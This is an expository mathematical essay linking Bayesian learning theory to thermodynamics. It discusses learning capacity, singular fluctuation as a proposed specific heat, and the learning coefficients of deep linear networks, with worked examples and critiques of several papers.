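A particle on a spring has a potential energy quadratic in its position. Its partition function is a Gaussian integral proportional to $\beta^{-1/2}$, so its average energy is $-\partial_\beta\log Z = 1/(2\beta)$, half a unit of temperature. The stiffness of the spring drops out. This is the equipartition theorem. Every quadratic degree of freedom holds the same thermal energy, and each contributes $1/2$ to the heat capacity (in units where Boltzmann's constant is 1). The heat capacity is

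$$C = \frac{dU}{dT} = -\beta^2\frac{dU}{d\beta} = \beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(E),$$

where $U$ is the average energy $E$. The last form says that a system which absorbs a lot of heat is one whose energy fluctuates a lot.

LaMont and Wiggins (2017), in *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference*, carry this over to learning. They follow Balasubramanian in taking $L_n$ as the energy and $n$ as the inverse temperature, then apply the textbook definitions. The average energy becomes $F_n - F_{n-1}$, which measures the loss on new data, as in Watanabe's exact relation. Averaging this difference over which observation is left out gives the leave-one-out cross-validation estimate, which statisticians already use.

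For a regular model with $d$ parameters that contains the truth, the average energy is

$$U = S + \frac{d}{2n},$$

where $S$, the entropy of the true distribution, plays the part of the ground-state energy. Each parameter costs $1/(2n)$ in prediction, whatever the likelihood looks like, just as each spring holds half a unit of temperature whatever its stiffness. LaMont and Wiggins read this as the mechanism behind Akaike's information criterion, or AIC, which estimates a model's performance on new data from its best fit and its number of parameters alone.

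They call the corresponding heat capacity the learning capacity:

$$C_n = -n^2\frac{dU}{dn} = -n^2\frac{d^2}{dn^2}\,\mathbb{E}[F_n].$$

The heat capacity $C_n$ measures how fast predictions improve as data accumulate. In a regular model it equals $d/2$, the same as for a free particle in $d$ dimensions. In a singular model the free energy contains the term $\lambda\log n$, and multiplying the second derivative of the free energy in $n$ by $-n^2$ gives $C_n = \lambda$.

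That last step applies Watanabe's theorem rather than deriving it. LaMont and Wiggins take the large-sample formula for $Z_n$ from his 2009 book, differentiate it, and write the answer as $\gamma/2$, so their $\gamma$ is twice $\lambda$. They leave out the $\log\log n$ term. Where valleys cross, that term lowers the learning capacity by about $(m-1)/\log n$, the same slowly shrinking correction as in the mean energy of $x^2y^2$.

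### Parameters that freeze out

The learning capacity is defined at every $n$, unlike $\lambda$, and LaMont and Wiggins are at their best on what it does before the asymptotic formula applies. Take a Gaussian with unknown mean in $d$ dimensions and a Gaussian prior that is worth $n_0$ observations. The average free energy is $nS + \frac d2\log(1+n/n_0)$, and so

$$C_n = \frac{d}{2}\,\frac{1}{(1+n_0/n)^2}.$$

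If the prior carries as much information as 10 observations, the learning capacity reaches a quarter of its final value after 10 observations and 83 per cent after 100. As long as the prior fixes the parameters, new data hardly improve the predictions. LaMont and Wiggins compare this with a gas in a box, where the positions of the molecules contribute nothing to the heat capacity because the walls confine them at any temperature.

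Parameters can also stop contributing to the learning capacity at low temperature. If the mean can only be a whole number, the learning capacity stays near $d/2$ while the posterior is much wider than 1, then falls to zero once the posterior concentrates on one integer. The heat capacity of a quantum system also falls to zero when the temperature is too low to reach the first excited state.

The learning capacity can also exceed $d/2$. Suppose the data are uniform between 0 and an unknown endpoint $\ell$. LaMont and Wiggins find a learning capacity of 1 for this single parameter, twice the regular value, at every sample size. An endpoint below the true one, $\ell_0$, is impossible as soon as an observation exceeds it. Above $\ell_0$, the excess loss is $\log(\ell/\ell_0)$, which is approximately linear near $\ell_0$. The density of states therefore has an exponent of 1, since the volume with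 loss below a small $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\varepsilon$. The height of a molecule above hard ground in a gravitational field contributes 1 to the heat capacity for the same reason. Watanabe's theorem doesn't cover this model because its loss is infinite on one side of the optimum.

LaMont and Wiggins propose to call a model sloppy when its learning capacity is below half its number of parameters. Physicists who work on models of biological systems had used the word for models whose Fisher matrix has eigenvalues spread over many orders of magnitude. LaMont and Wiggins object that this older definition depends on how the model is parameterized. Under that definition, an ordinary Gaussian model with very different variances in different directions would count as sloppy, though it predicts no better than any other regular model.

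Because the learning capacity is the slope of a learning curve, one can in principle measure it without knowing the loss function. If $\lambda = 100$, going from $n = 10{,}000$ to 20,000 observations should lower the loss on new data by $\lambda/(2n)$, or 0.005 nats. Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023) report in *Learning Capacity* that, for many deep networks trained on typical data sets, the learning capacity is a tiny fraction of the number of weights and correlates well with the test loss. They also find that it depends on the sample size and levels off when the sample is very small or very large. So a value measured at one $n$ is an effective number of parameters at that $n$, and it should be called $\lambda$ only if $n$ is on the upper plateau.

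### A mixture of two exponentials

LaMont and Wiggins test their account on one singular model. A population contains two chemical species that decay at different rates, and the data are lifetimes $t$, with density

$$(1-p)\,k_1e^{-k_1t} + p\,k_2e^{-k_2t}.$$

The model has three free parameters: the rates $k_1$ and $k_2$ and the share $p$ of the second species. LaMont and Wiggins compute the learning capacity numerically at $n = 100$. When the true population is an even mixture with rates 1 and 10, they get 1.5, half the number of parameters. When the true population has only the first species, they get 0.61. They explain the lower value by saying that only $k_1$ still effectively describes the model.

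One parameter would give 0.5, but the explanation overlooks $p$. If the second species is absent, the data cannot determine its rate, $k_2$, but they do constrain $p$ to be near 0. Near any fixed $k_2$ other than 1, the loss is quadratic in both $k_1-1$ and $p$, so the local coefficient is 1.

The model's own coefficient is smaller than that, because there is another way to imitate a single species, which is to give both species nearly the same rate. The methods for small loss functions give its value. Set $z_i = 1-1/k_i$, which is zero when the rate has its true value of 1. For small deviations from the truth the excess loss is then

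$$K \approx \tfrac12\left(M_1^2 + M_2^2 + \dots\right), \qquad M_j = (1-p)\,z_1^j + p\,z_2^j .$$

(The density divided by the true one is a sum of the $M_j$ times Laguerre polynomials, which are orthogonal under $e^{-t}$.) Take $u = M_1$ as a coordinate in place of $z_1$. Where $u=0$, the next term is $M_2 = p\,z_2^2/(1-p)$, so for small $p$ the loss behaves like

$$u^2 + p^2z_2^4 .$$

This is the loss of Watanabe's three-parameter network with the variables renamed, so it gives $1/2+1/4$. Intermediate values of $p$ give the same sum, and so do values near 1, by exchanging the species. With a bounded prior that is positive where both rates equal 1, the learning coefficient is therefore $3/4$.

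The computed value, 0.61, lies between the other two candidates, 0.5 and 0.75. The sample is probably too small for the learning capacity to have reached its asymptotic value. An even mixture of rates 0.73 and 1.6 has the same mean lifetime as a single species with rate 1, and its excess loss is only about 0.01. With 100 observations that is one unit of $nK$, too little to affect the posterior much. One would expect a learning capacity below $\lambda$ until the data confine the rates.

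The prior is a worse problem. LaMont and Wiggins use a prior equal to 1 over all rates, which can't be normalised. As $k_2$ grows, the second species describes lifetimes too short to occur in the sample, and the likelihood, integrated over $p$ and $k_1$, approaches a positive constant. The integral over $k_2$ is therefore infinite. Any numerical calculation has to cut the rates off at some maximum, and the result depends on that maximum. If it is far above $n$, most of the posterior is at very large $k_2$, where the loss is linear in $p$ and quadratic in $k_1-1$, and the learning capacity is $1+1/2 = 1.5$, the same as in the regular case. So the reported 0.61 doesn't confirm that one parameter is left or contradict $3/4$. Repeating the calculation with a bounded prior at several sample sizes would show whether the value rises with $n$.

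### Plummer's specific heat

Physicists have given less attention to Watanabe's other constant, the singular fluctuation $\nu$. *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (Plummer, 2026), a preprint first posted in December 2025 and revised in March 2026, sets out to explain what it measures. Plummer starts from the tempered posterior, whose energy is $nL_n(w)$ and whose specific heat is $\beta^2$ times the variance of that energy. Since $\nu$ is also built from a posterior variance of log-likelihoods, Plummer concludes that it equals the specific heat up to a factor, and so is the curvature of the free energy with respect to $\beta$. On this reading, $\lambda$ measures how fast a model learns, and $\nu$ measures how much the posterior still fluctuates afterwards in ways that affect predictions.

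Much of this is right and useful. Plummer is correct that WAIC works in singular models because its penalty is a sum of posterior variances rather than a count of parameters. A direction in parameter space that leaves the predictions unchanged adds nothing to the penalty. He also acknowledges that the definition of $\nu$ is already in Watanabe's work and that he is reorganising known identities.

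He ran two experiments, sampling the posterior at seven values of $\beta$ from 0.25 to 2. In the first, the data were 200 points from an even mixture of two Gaussians with means $-1$ and $1$ and unit variance, and the model had to learn the means and the mixing weight. His estimate of $\nu$ and the posterior variance of the share of points assigned to one component both fell smoothly as $\beta$ rose. In the second, the model was a linear map from eight inputs to six outputs, written as a product of two matrices of rank 2, and the true map also had rank 2. His estimate of $\nu$ fell together with the posterior variances of the map's overall size and effective rank. In both experiments, the average gap between test and training error agreed with $2\nu/n$ within sampling error.

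These experiments can't distinguish $\nu$ from the alternatives, because both models are regular once one removes the redundancy in their parameters. The two Gaussians have different means, so the best parameters are unique up to swapping the labels. With three parameters, Watanabe's theory gives $\lambda = \nu = 3/2$ at every $\beta$. In the matrix model, the fitted rank equals the true rank, and the best parameters form a smooth set of dimension 4 in a space of 28 weights. Collective coordinates give $\lambda = 12$, or 12.5 with the unknown noise level, and $\nu$ has the same value.

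The falling curves are also hard to interpret, since almost any posterior variance shrinks as $\beta$ grows. The estimator that Plummer writes down is $\beta^2/2$ times the sum of the single-point variances. If 200 points were enough for the asymptotic theory, this estimator would rise in proportion to $\beta$ in the Gaussian mixture, from about 0.4 to 3, but he reports a fall. Either the plotted curve has a different normalisation or the sample is too small. A small sample is a plausible explanation because two unit Gaussians two standard deviations apart add up to a single flat-topped hump, although Plummer describes them as well separated.

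### The step that fails

The specific-heat argument depends on one equation, which Plummer uses in the proof of his main corollary:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{Var}\bigl[\log p(X_i|w)\bigr] = \mathrm{Var}\Bigl[\sum_{i=1}^n\log p(X_i|w)\Bigr].$$

Half the left side, averaged over data sets, tends to $\nu$ at $\beta = 1$ as $n$ grows. The right side is the variance of the energy. The two sides would be equal if the log-likelihoods of different observations were uncorrelated under the posterior, but they are correlated because they all depend on the same $w$.

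The following check is a fresh calculation and not taken from a published source. Take a Gaussian with unknown mean $\mu$, known variance 1 and a flat prior. The posterior is $\mu = \bar X+\delta$, where $\delta$ is Gaussian with variance $1/n$. Let $r_i = X_i-\bar X$. Then

$$\log p(X_i|\mu) = \text{const} - \tfrac12r_i^2 + r_i\,\delta - \tfrac12\delta^2 ,$$

and its posterior variance is $r_i^2/n + 1/(2n^2)$. Summing over the data gives the sample variance plus $1/(2n)$, which tends to 1. Now add up the log-likelihoods before taking the variance. The terms $r_i\delta$ cancel, because the deviations from the sample mean sum to zero. What remains is $-n\delta^2/2$, and its variance is exactly $1/2$.

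So the two sides tend to 1 and $1/2$. Half of the first is $\nu = 1/2$, the correct value for one regular parameter, while half of the second is $1/4$. When $\mu$ rises, observations above the sample mean become more likely and those below it become less likely, so their log-likelihoods move in opposite directions, and at the best fit these changes cancel in the total. The first side leaves out this cancellation, like a heat capacity for a magnet computed by adding up the energy fluctuations of each bond and ignoring the correlations between bonds.

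The correct heat capacity of this example is $1/2$, which happens to equal $\nu$. One could therefore hope to save the identification by dropping the factor of one half. A small change to the example rules that out. Keep the model the same, with its assumed variance of 1, but let the data have variance 4. The single-point variances now add up to 4, so $\nu = 2$. The total doesn't involve the spread of the data at all, and the heat capacity is still $1/2$. The model is regular, so the mismatch has nothing to do with singularities. (It agrees with the general formula $\nu = \frac12\mathrm{tr}(IJ^{-1})$ that Watanabe gives for regular models, where $I$ is the covariance matrix of the gradient of the log-likelihood and $J$ is the curvature of the loss.)

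Plummer's curvature identity also has the wrong sign, though this causes no further errors. He defines the free energy as $F = -\log Z/\beta$, and the identity sets the second derivative of $\beta F$ with respect to $\beta$ equal to the variance of the energy. But $\beta F = -\log Z$, so its first derivative is the average energy, which falls as $\beta$ rises, and its second derivative is minus the variance. His summary of the physics earlier in the paper has the minus sign.

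Plummer's sequel, *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026), is dated four days after that revision and corrects some of these problems. It uses the curvature of $\log Z$, with the right sign. It now defines heat capacity as the variance of the total log-likelihood, and WAIC's penalty separately as the sum of the single-point variances. It also weakens the claim about $\nu$, which is now the leading contribution of the log-likelihood fluctuations to the curvature at large $n$.

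The sequel tempers three models: a symmetric Gaussian mixture, a reduced-rank regression and a network with ten hidden units. In each, Plummer tracks a measure of how much structure the posterior uses, such as the effective number of active units. He also tracks the measure's susceptibility, which he defines as $\beta$ times its posterior variance. The susceptibility peaks at some intermediate $\beta$, which he interprets as a sign of reorganisation resembling a phase transition, though he calls the experiments illustrative.

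A peak of this kind can appear without any reorganisation. In the Gaussian mean example, with a unit Gaussian prior and a sample whose mean is zero, the susceptibility of $\mu^2$ is $2\beta/(1+\beta n)^2$, which peaks at $\beta n = 1$. The posterior has no competing regions. The peak arises because the susceptibility is $\beta$ times the variance of $\mu^2$, and the variance eventually falls faster than $1/\beta$. It marks the point where the data begin to outweigh the prior.

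### The heat capacity in beta

The softer claim can be tested against Watanabe's formula for the training error of a parameter drawn at random from the tempered posterior. He calls it the Gibbs training error, and Watanabe derived it in 2007 for models that contain the truth. *Equations of States in Statistical Learning for a Nonparametrizable and Regular Case* (2009) lists it beside the formula for the summed single-point variance, $2\nu/\beta$. Hayashi, Kutsuna and Takamuku (2025), in *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models*, state the same expansion without requiring that the model contain the truth. Multiplied by $n$, it is the average energy:

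$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\langle nL_n(w)\rangle_\beta\bigr] = nL(w_0) + \frac\lambda\beta - \nu(\beta) + o(1).$$

To get the heat capacity, differentiate with respect to $\beta$ and multiply by $-\beta^2$. Assuming that the small remainder stays small after differentiation, the result is

$$C_\beta = \lambda + \beta^2\,\nu'(\beta).$$

The main term of $C_\beta$ is $\lambda$, not the singular fluctuation $\nu$, which enters only through its rate of change with $\beta$. In a regular model $\nu$ doesn't depend on $\beta$, so this term vanishes and $C_\beta = d/2$, as equipartition requires. The sequel assigns $\lambda$ to the slope of the free energy and $\nu$ to its curvature, but in the formula both appear in the slope with respect to $\beta$, and the curvature contains $\lambda/\beta^2$ and $\nu'$.

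All three quantities differ in the model $y = w^2x$ with zero true slope. Here $\lambda = 1/4$ and $\nu(1) \approx 0.173$, as before, and integrating numerically over the noise gives $C_\beta \approx 0.277$ at $\beta = 1$. The difference of 0.027 between $C_\beta$ and $\lambda$ is consistent with how fast $\nu$ changes, since $\nu$ rises from 0.136 at very small $\beta$ to 0.173 at $\beta = 1$ and its growth is slowing. The table lists the examples, all at $\beta = 1$ and large $n$. Its values come from the calculations above, except for those of $\lambda$ and $\nu$ that follow from Watanabe's formulas.

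| Model | Sample-size heat capacity ($\lambda$) | Heat capacity in $\beta$ | Singular fluctuation $\nu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mean, data variance 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gaussian mean, data variance 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| $y = w^2x$, true slope zero | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.17 |

Watanabe's 2007 paper gives a more direct description of $\nu$ than specific heat. There, $\nu(\beta)$ is $\beta n$ times the difference between the training error of a single parameter drawn from the posterior and the training error of the prediction averaged over the whole posterior. Averaging predictions always lowers the loss, and the reduction on each observation is, to leading order, half the posterior variance of its log-likelihood. The variances for individual observations appear because the predictive distribution is averaged separately at each observation, a step that is absent from a heat capacity.

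### Why sample size and beta are not interchangeable

The two papers use the same correspondence between statistics and physics but choose different quantities as the inverse temperature. LaMont and Wiggins use $n$, and Plummer uses $\beta$. In an appendix, LaMont and Wiggins acknowledge that $\beta$ has practical advantages. It is continuous, and it connects the ordinary posterior with the best fit, which is why people use it to speed up sampling. But they prefer $n$, because only $\beta=1$ corresponds to Bayesian inference and because the average energy in $\beta$ is not the loss on new data. They add that at large samples the two choices have many similar properties.

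Their preference also concerns model selection. From the sample-size free energy they define an entropy, the logarithm of the number of models consistent with the data, and they choose the prior so that this entropy is close to zero for every true parameter. In a large regular model, this yields Jeffreys' prior multiplied by $(n/2\pi)^{d/2}e^{-d}$. The factor $n^{d/2}$ cancels the $\frac d2\log n$ in the free energy and leaves a penalty of $d$, the penalty in AIC. Raising the likelihood to a power $\beta$ doesn't give this result. However, the prior now changes with the sample size, and LaMont and Wiggins concede that the procedure is no longer Bayesian in the classical sense.

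For regular models, the two heat capacities agree exactly in the large-sample limit. For singular models they don't, and the integral at the end of Watanabe's proof shows why. If we replace the empirical loss by its average, the exponent is $-\beta nK(w)$, so $\beta$ and $n$ appear only as a product and both heat capacities equal $\lambda$. With real data and $t = \beta nK$, the exponent is $-t + \sqrt{\beta t}\,\xi$, as before, where $\beta$ also appears on its own.

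The sample size no longer appears in this exponent. Apart from logarithms, it appears only in the prefactor $(\beta n)^{-\lambda}$. Doubling $n$ shrinks the region of plausible parameters without changing the strength of the noise there relative to the energy. Doubling $\beta$ shrinks the region by the same amount but also makes the noise stronger by a factor of $\sqrt2$. Lowering the temperature at fixed data gives more weight to the same random sample, whereas adding data supplies a new sample. In a regular model, the stronger noise only moves the centre of the well, so the energy fluctuations don't change. In the $w^2x$ model, $w^2$ cannot be negative, so the noise changes the shape of the distribution.

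Thermodynamic integration, a standard way to compute free energies, integrates the average energy over $\beta$ from 0 to 1. The noise term $-\nu(\beta)$ contributes $-\int_0^1\nu(\beta)\,d\beta$ to the result. This lowers the free energy by about 0.16 nats for $w^2x$ and by half a nat for the Gaussian mean, the same half nat by which Balasubramanian's averaged energy overstates the free energy. So $\nu$ does have a thermodynamic role as a first derivative, the rate at which the noise lowers $-\log Z$ as $\beta$ increases.

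The distinction matters most for measuring $\lambda$. The sample-size version requires training on many samples of several sizes and taking a second difference of a noisy curve. The $\beta$ version needs only one posterior, but at $\beta = 1$ in the $w^2x$ model its average is 11 per cent too high, and its value on a single data set ranges from about 0.18 to 0.45, excluding the most extreme 3 per cent of samples. Both problems shrink as $\beta$ falls and the noise weakens. Hayashi and colleagues quote an estimator by Imai that uses a low $\beta$. It is $\beta^2$ times the posterior variance of $nL_n$, evaluated at $\beta = 1/\log n$, and it converges to $\lambda$.

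## Deep linear networks, solved by algebraic geometry and by statistical physics

Testing an estimate of $\lambda$ requires a network whose exact $\lambda$ is known. Mathematicians have derived it for deep linear networks using algebraic geometry, and physicists have solved the same networks using statistical physics.

A deep linear network multiplies its input by $L$ weight matrices in turn,

$$f(x) = W_L\cdots W_2W_1\,x .$$

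A deep linear network has $H_0$ inputs, $H_L$ outputs and hidden layers of widths $H_1,\dots,H_{L-1}$. Let the data be $y = C_0x$ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, where $C_0$ is a matrix the network can represent. The network computes only the product $C = W_L\cdots W_1$, so it can represent only functions that linear regression can. But its excess loss is a polynomial of degree $2L$ in the weights. Up to constant factors that don't change $\lambda$ or $m$, this loss is the sum of the squared entries of $C-C_0$.

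The model is singular because the weights are redundant. For any invertible matrix $G$, replacing $W_1$ by $GW_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2G^{-1}$ leaves the product $W_2W_1$ unchanged, so the best weights form continuous families. When $C_0$ has lower rank than the layers allow, several such families cross.

### Aoyagi's formula

Statisticians call the two-layer network reduced-rank regression. Aoyagi (2005), in *Stochastic Complexities of Reduced Rank Regression in Bayesian Estimation*, a paper written with Watanabe, found its learning coefficient by resolving the singularities. In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for any depth, which Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, restates and extends to networks with bias terms. (Biases in every layer add only half the number of outputs to $\lambda$.)

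For two layers, let $r$ be the rank of $C_0$ and let $M_i = H_i - r$ be the width that each layer has to spare. If no $M_i$ exceeds the sum of the other two, then

$$\lambda = \frac{r(H_0+H_2-r)}2 + \frac{(M_0+M_1+M_2)^2 - 2(M_0^2+M_1^2+M_2^2)+\epsilon}{8},$$

where $\epsilon$ is 1 if $M_0+M_1+M_2$ is odd and 0 if it is even. The multiplicity $m$ is 2 in the odd case and 1 in the even case. If one $M_i$ is larger than the other two together, half the product of the two smaller ones replaces the second term, and $m=1$.

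The matrices of rank $r$ form a surface of dimension $r(H_0+H_2-r)$, and the data determine every direction along it, which explains the first term. The second term is the increase due to hidden width beyond $r$. For Watanabe's 2007 experiment with six hidden units, the formula gives $13.5 + 3.5 = 17$, the exact coefficient used to predict the test error of 0.034.

When the hidden layer is wide enough that $H_1 \ge H_0+H_2-r$, the formula gives $\lambda = H_0H_2/2$, the same value as for linear regression with no hidden layer.

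### Two 2-by-2 matrices

A linear network with two 2-by-2 weight matrices has eight weights, so the BIC would use $\lambda = 4$. If the true product of the matrices is zero, the loss near the origin is quartic in all eight weights, and power counting gives $8\times\frac14 = 2$. Aoyagi's formula gives $(36-24)/8 = 3/2$.

As with the parabola, power counting at the origin misses the volume along the flat set. The product $W_2W_1$ can vanish in three ways:

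- $W_1 = 0$ and $W_2$ is arbitrary, which leaves four free weights.
- $W_2 = 0$ and $W_1$ is arbitrary, which also leaves four.
- Both matrices have rank 1, and $W_2$ sends the columns of $W_1$ to zero. Choosing $W_2$ takes three parameters and choosing $W_1$ takes two more.

The rank-1 pairs thus form a set of dimension 5 and codimension 3. At an ordinary point of the set, the loss is quadratic in the three remaining directions, so collective coordinates give $\lambda = 3/2$, which agrees with the formula. This set is easy to miss because the symmetry $G$ alone gives at most four flat directions, and the obvious solutions, with one matrix equal to zero, also have four.

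A physicist can confirm the value by integrating out one layer at a time. (The calculation is not taken from a published source.) Let the inputs be uncorrelated with variance 1, and give every weight a Gaussian prior with variance 1. For fixed $W_2$ with singular values $a_1>a_2$, the integral over $W_1$ is Gaussian and gives $1/[(1+na_1^2)(1+na_2^2)]$. Random-matrix theory supplies the density of the singular values, so

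$$Z = \int\!\!\int_{a_1>a_2>0}\frac{(a_1^2-a_2^2)\,e^{-(a_1^2+a_2^2)/2}}{(1+na_1^2)(1+na_2^2)}\,da_1\,da_2 \;\approx\; \left(\frac{\pi}{2n}\right)^{3/2}.$$

The integral comes mostly from matrices close to rank 1, with singular values $a_1$ of order 1 and $a_2$ of order $1/\sqrt n$. The region around the origin, where both singular values are of order $1/\sqrt n$, contributes only a term of order $n^{-2}$. Power counting gave the right exponent for this region, but the region's share of the posterior goes to zero as $n$ grows.

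The same argument works for two layers of any widths when the true product is zero. Number the singular values of $W_2$ from the smallest. The $j$-th can stay of order 1, which costs a factor $n^{-H_0/2}$ from the integral over $W_1$. Or it can shrink to order $1/\sqrt n$, which costs $n^{-(2j-1+|H_2-H_1|)/2}$, because singular values repel each other and small ones are rare. The cheaper option wins each time:

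$$\lambda = \frac12\sum_{j=1}^{\min(H_1,H_2)}\min\bigl(H_0,\;2j-1+|H_2-H_1|\bigr).$$

A tie between the options produces one logarithm, so $m=2$. A little algebra shows that this sum equals Aoyagi's formula at $r=0$ for all widths. For three layers of width 3, the sum is $(1+3+3)/2 = 7/2$ with a tie, and her formula gives the same result.

### When counting flat directions is enough

For a general loss, half the codimension of the flat set is only an upper bound on $\lambda$, as the cusp showed. In *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024) prove that the bound is exact for deep linear networks of every depth, which they describe as "mildly singular". For these networks, $\lambda$ is therefore half the number of directions across the largest smooth piece of the flat set, and the crossings can only affect $m$.

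The proof still depends on the algebra. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi calculate the codimension independently, using the theory of quiver representations (which classifies chains of linear maps up to changes of basis), and then show that it is twice Aoyagi's coefficient. Without her resolution of singularities they would have only the upper bound. The theorem also covers only the smallest coefficient over all the best weights. They expected the same rule to hold at each individual point but left the proof to later work. Developmental interpretability needs the pointwise version, since training arrives at one point.

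The largest piece can also be hard to find. A deep network's flat set typically has many pieces of different dimensions, depending on where the chain of matrices loses each direction. For layers of widths 7, 7, 8, 9, 12 and 13, three pieces tie for the largest, each of codimension 39, so $\lambda = 19.5$, although the network has 441 weights. Only the four narrowest layers matter here, and rearranging the layers would not change $\lambda$. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi found that invariance surprising, because rearranging the layers changes the number of weights and the number of pieces.

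Depth lowers $\lambda$ only up to a point. The table shows networks in which every layer has 10 units and the true product is zero. The last column is the sum of the two middle terms of the free-energy formula for a million samples.

| Weight matrices | Half the number of weights | $\lambda$ | $m$ | $\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 1 | 691 |
| 2 | 100 | 37.5 | 1 | 518 |
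| 5 | 250 | 30 | 1 | 414 |
| 10 | 500 | 27.5 | 1 | 380 |
| 25 | 1,250 | 27.5 | 151 | −14 |

Once there are at least as many matrices as units per layer, $\lambda$ stops falling, but Aoyagi's multiplicity starts to grow with depth. (The multiplicity formula printed by Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi omits her final $+1$, so it gives 1 instead of 2 for the $abx$ model.) The −14 in the last row is at least 14 nats too low, because with the averaged loss $Z$ is an average of numbers no greater than 1, so $-\log Z$ cannot be negative. The formula treats the remainder as bounded, which is correct as $n$ grows at a fixed depth. But the remainder rises with depth, and even at a million samples the asymptotic formula is useless for this small network.

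### Integrating out the layers

Li and Sompolinsky (2020), in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, avoid that problem by sending the sample size $n$, the number of inputs $H_0$ and the hidden width $H$ to infinity together, with the ratios $n/H$ and $n/H_0$ fixed, while the number $h$ of hidden layers stays finite. The main calculation has one output. Each weight has a Gaussian prior with variance $\sigma^2$ divided by the width of the layer below.

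Their temperature $T$ is the assumed variance of the label noise. They mostly study the limit $T\to0$, where only weights that fit the training data exactly have nonzero probability. Such weights exist when there are fewer samples than input dimensions, and they give infinitely many different linear maps.

They integrate out the output weights, which is a Gaussian integral, as for the 2-by-2 matrices. The result depends on the remaining weights only through the overlaps between the hidden activations that pairs of training inputs produce. Integrating out the next layer gives an expression of the same form, except that a single number now rescales the overlaps. One can therefore repeat the step down to the inputs. In the large limit the final rescaling factor $u$ solves an ordinary equation. At $\sigma=1$ it is

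$$1-u = \frac nH\left(1-\frac{s}{u^h}\right),\qquad s = \frac{H_0}{n}\,\|\theta_*\|^2 ,$$

where $\theta_*$ is the shortest weight vector of a one-layer model that fits the data. The number $s$ estimates the strength of the true signal from the part that the sample reveals.

The network's average prediction is that of $\theta_*$, whatever the width and depth. Its variance is $u^h$ times the variance of a network without hidden layers. With one hidden layer whose width equals the number of samples, $u = \sqrt s$. A weak signal with $s=1/4$ then halves the predictor's variance compared with an infinitely wide network, where $u=1$, and a strong signal with $s=4$ doubles it. So the error on new data rises with width when $s<1$ and falls when $s>1$. As the depth goes to infinity at $\sigma=1$, $u^h$ tends to $s$, so a deep network learns the scale of its predictions from the data.

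*Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (Hanin and Zlokapa, 2022) gives the exact marginal likelihood and exact predictions without taking any limit. The results hold for any data set, depth and widths, given one output, noise-free fitting and $n\le H_0$. The formulas contain Meijer G-functions, special functions that here describe products of independent random variables. At fixed depth, the large-network formula matches Li and Sompolinsky's equation after a change of variable.

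Hanin and Zlokapa then let the depth grow as well. If the depth $h$ and sample size $n$ are large but much smaller than the width $H$, the result depends on these three quantities only through an effective depth $D = hn/H$. In directions that the training inputs do not cover, the predictor's variance is $s/(1+t)$ times a factor that is the same for every architecture, where $t$ solves $s = (1+t)e^{Dt}$. The marginal likelihood favours the variance at $t=0$. For $s=4$, the network has 25 per cent of this favoured variance at $D=0$, 56 per cent at $D=1$ and 89 per cent at $D=10$. The log marginal likelihood rises at a rate of $nt^2/4$ per unit of $D$, which is about 160 nats for 1,000 samples at $s=4$ and $D=1$.

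Hanin and Zlokapa give a Bayesian reason to prefer deep networks, but it depends on fixing the prior at $\sigma=1$ in advance. A shallow network does equally well if one tunes its prior to the data, with $\sigma^2 = s^{1/(h+1)}$.

### One output, where both answers apply

For a network with one output, $C$ is a single vector $\theta$ with $H_0$ components, and one can compare the two theories directly. Under the Gaussian prior, $\|\theta\|^2$ is proportional to a product of independent chi-squared variables, one for the input layer and one for each hidden layer, each with as many degrees of freedom as its layer has units. A chi-squared variable with $k$ degrees of freedom is below a small $\varepsilon$ with probability proportional to $\varepsilon^{k/2}$. When the product is very small, the most likely reason is therefore that the variable for the narrowest layer is small.

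If the true $\theta$ is zero, the excess loss is proportional to $\|\theta\|^2$, so $\lambda$ is half the narrowest width and $m$ is the number of layers that share it. Aoyagi's formula gives the same answer, and so does the leading power of the Meijer G-functions for a weak signal. So for zero signal and one output, Aoyagi's result follows from Hanin and Zlokapa's formula at every depth, without a resolution of singularities.

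If the true $\theta$ is not zero, her formula gives $\lambda = H_0/2$ and $m=1$ for every depth, exactly as in linear regression. Up to order $\log n$, singular learning theory therefore gives no preference for depth. The preference that Hanin and Zlokapa calculate comes from the prior density at the true $\theta$, which is part of the bounded remainder $R_n$ in Watanabe's formula. For a fixed network, its contribution eventually becomes negligible next to $\log n$, but in a wide network trained on a comparable number of samples it can amount to hundreds of nats.

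The reverse is not possible in general, because the two numbers $\lambda$ and $m$ don't determine $u$ or any prediction on a new input. The proportional limit also loses information, since the expansions for large networks discard terms of order $\log n$. For networks with many outputs, neither physics paper yields Aoyagi's coefficients. Watanabe leaves the large-scale limit of layered machines for future work.

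When there are more samples than inputs, the theories seem to disagree because they treat temperature differently. Li and Sompolinsky find that at zero temperature a deep network predicts exactly what a single layer fitted by least squares predicts. By contrast, for 10 inputs, 5 hidden units, one output and no signal, $\lambda$ is 2.5, which gives a Bayesian learner half the test error of linear regression. At zero temperature, all the posterior probability is on the best fit to the sample, however little prior volume surrounds it. With label noise of variance 1, many values of $\theta$ fit almost equally well, and the posterior puts more weight on those near zero, where the prior has most of its volume.

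### Noise without a random field

Hanin and Zlokapa's exact formula holds for the given data set, so they have no disorder to average over. The free-energy formula also has a short proof for random data in this model, because the noise enters only through the matrix $D_C = C-C_0$, and in terms of $D_C$ the problem is ordinary linear regression. Write $S_x$ for the sample covariance of the inputs and $\Xi = n^{-1/2}\sum_i\epsilon_ix_i^{\mathsf T}$ for the correlation of the label noise with the inputs. Then

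$$nK_n = \frac n2\,\mathrm{tr}\bigl(D_CS_xD_C^{\mathsf T}\bigr) - \sqrt n\,\mathrm{tr}\bigl(D_C\,\Xi^{\mathsf T}\bigr).$$

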